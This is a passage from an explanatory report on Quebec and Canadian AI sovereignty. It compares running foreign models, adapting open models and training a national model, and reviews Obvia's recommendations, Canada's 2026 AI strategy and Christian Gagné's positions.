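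The IID also accepts American help. In July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawn models became available again, Université Laval (2026) announced that the company had given the institute more than $1 million in credits for its Claude models. Some of the research will test how well AI models work in Quebec French and Indigenous languages. Gagné presented the gift as recognition that the institute's research was at the frontier. Testing American models before deciding whether to replace them is not contradictory, but the institute now relies on an American company for some of that work.

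### The case against a national model

The table compares the main options, from the cheapest to start to the most expensive.

| Option | Could the US government cut off access? | Does the CLOUD Act reach the data? | Fit with Quebec French |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model on an American cloud | Yes, at short notice | Yes | Depends on the American developer |
| Foreign open model on Canadian-controlled servers | Not to a copy already downloaded | Not if the operator is outside US jurisdiction | Often poor, according to Gagné |
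| Open model with further training on Quebec texts, on the same servers | Not to a copy already downloaded | Not if the operator is outside US jurisdiction | Probably better |
| New model trained in Canada, on the same servers | No, though new chips would probably be American | Not if the operator is outside US jurisdiction | Potentially the best, with enough good Quebec data |

Adapting an open model and running it in Canada would achieve most of what Gagné wants. Training a new one would also give Canada control over the original data, and therefore over some of the values and errors the model learns. But training is expensive, and the new model would probably lag behind foreign ones unless the government kept paying for new versions. Canada could also pay for a national model and still depend on foreign companies if users preferred ChatGPT or Claude.

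The best reason for a country to pay to train its own large model is insurance. Adapting open models only works while foreign developers keep releasing good ones, and they could stop. A country that had never trained a large model would then be stuck with aging ones and few people who knew how to replace them. The value of the insurance depends mostly on how likely developers are to stop, which Gagné doesn't discuss in the article. A smaller project, or one shared with other countries, might preserve the skills for less money.

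A working group of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec warned in 2023 that it can be hard to establish who is responsible for open models and that nothing guarantees that people won't misuse them. A national model would face the same problems if its developers released it openly, as the Swiss did with theirs.

### Obvia's advice to Ottawa

*Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Saba and Langlois, 2025), from October 2025, a month before Gagné's talk, presents Obvia's recommendations to the federal government for its next AI strategy. It sets out seven priorities: social science, skills, the environment, ethics and citizen participation, cultural diversity, data protection, and disclosure standards. These do not include a Canadian model. Gagné is not listed as an author or contributor.

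Saba and Langlois mention Canada's dependence on foreign technology, but they see it partly as a result of slow AI adoption. Only 12.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2025. They recommend helping organizations adopt AI and coordinating innovation, training and regulation. A national model would do little for a small business without trained staff or usable data, so their advice addresses a problem that Gagné's doesn't.

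The two positions overlap on culture. Saba and Langlois want to protect it mainly through rules on platforms, copyright and transparency, much as the book project's white paper proposes, while Gagné wants models with better knowledge of Quebec. Both approaches could be useful, but the positions are in more tension over energy, because Saba and Langlois want a national strategy to reduce AI's environmental impact and training another large model would add to that impact.

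Obvia has since given sovereignty more attention. The program of its spring 2026 conference includes a panel on sovereign AI in health and a session on whether digital sovereignty helps climate action or is a blind spot (Obvia, 2026). The Gouvernement du Canada's *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada*, released on June 4, 2026, eight days before the US action against Anthropic, allows for both approaches. Its main emphasis is on adoption, according to Berdnikoff (2026) in *IA pour tous*, but one of its pillars is to build the foundations of sovereign AI. There is no known evidence that Gagné influenced the strategy.

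### Extreme risk and binding regulation

Gagné has no known public position on extreme AI risk, a pause in AI development or binding regulation. His comments on national AI and on Laval's 2026 projects don't address these questions. His IVADO grant under the theme "safe and aligned AI" shows a research interest, but not a particular view on policy. He comes closest to the subject in his comment on the test bench for public services, when he said that his institute could evaluate how AI performs in real use, identify its limits and help establish the conditions for deploying it responsibly.
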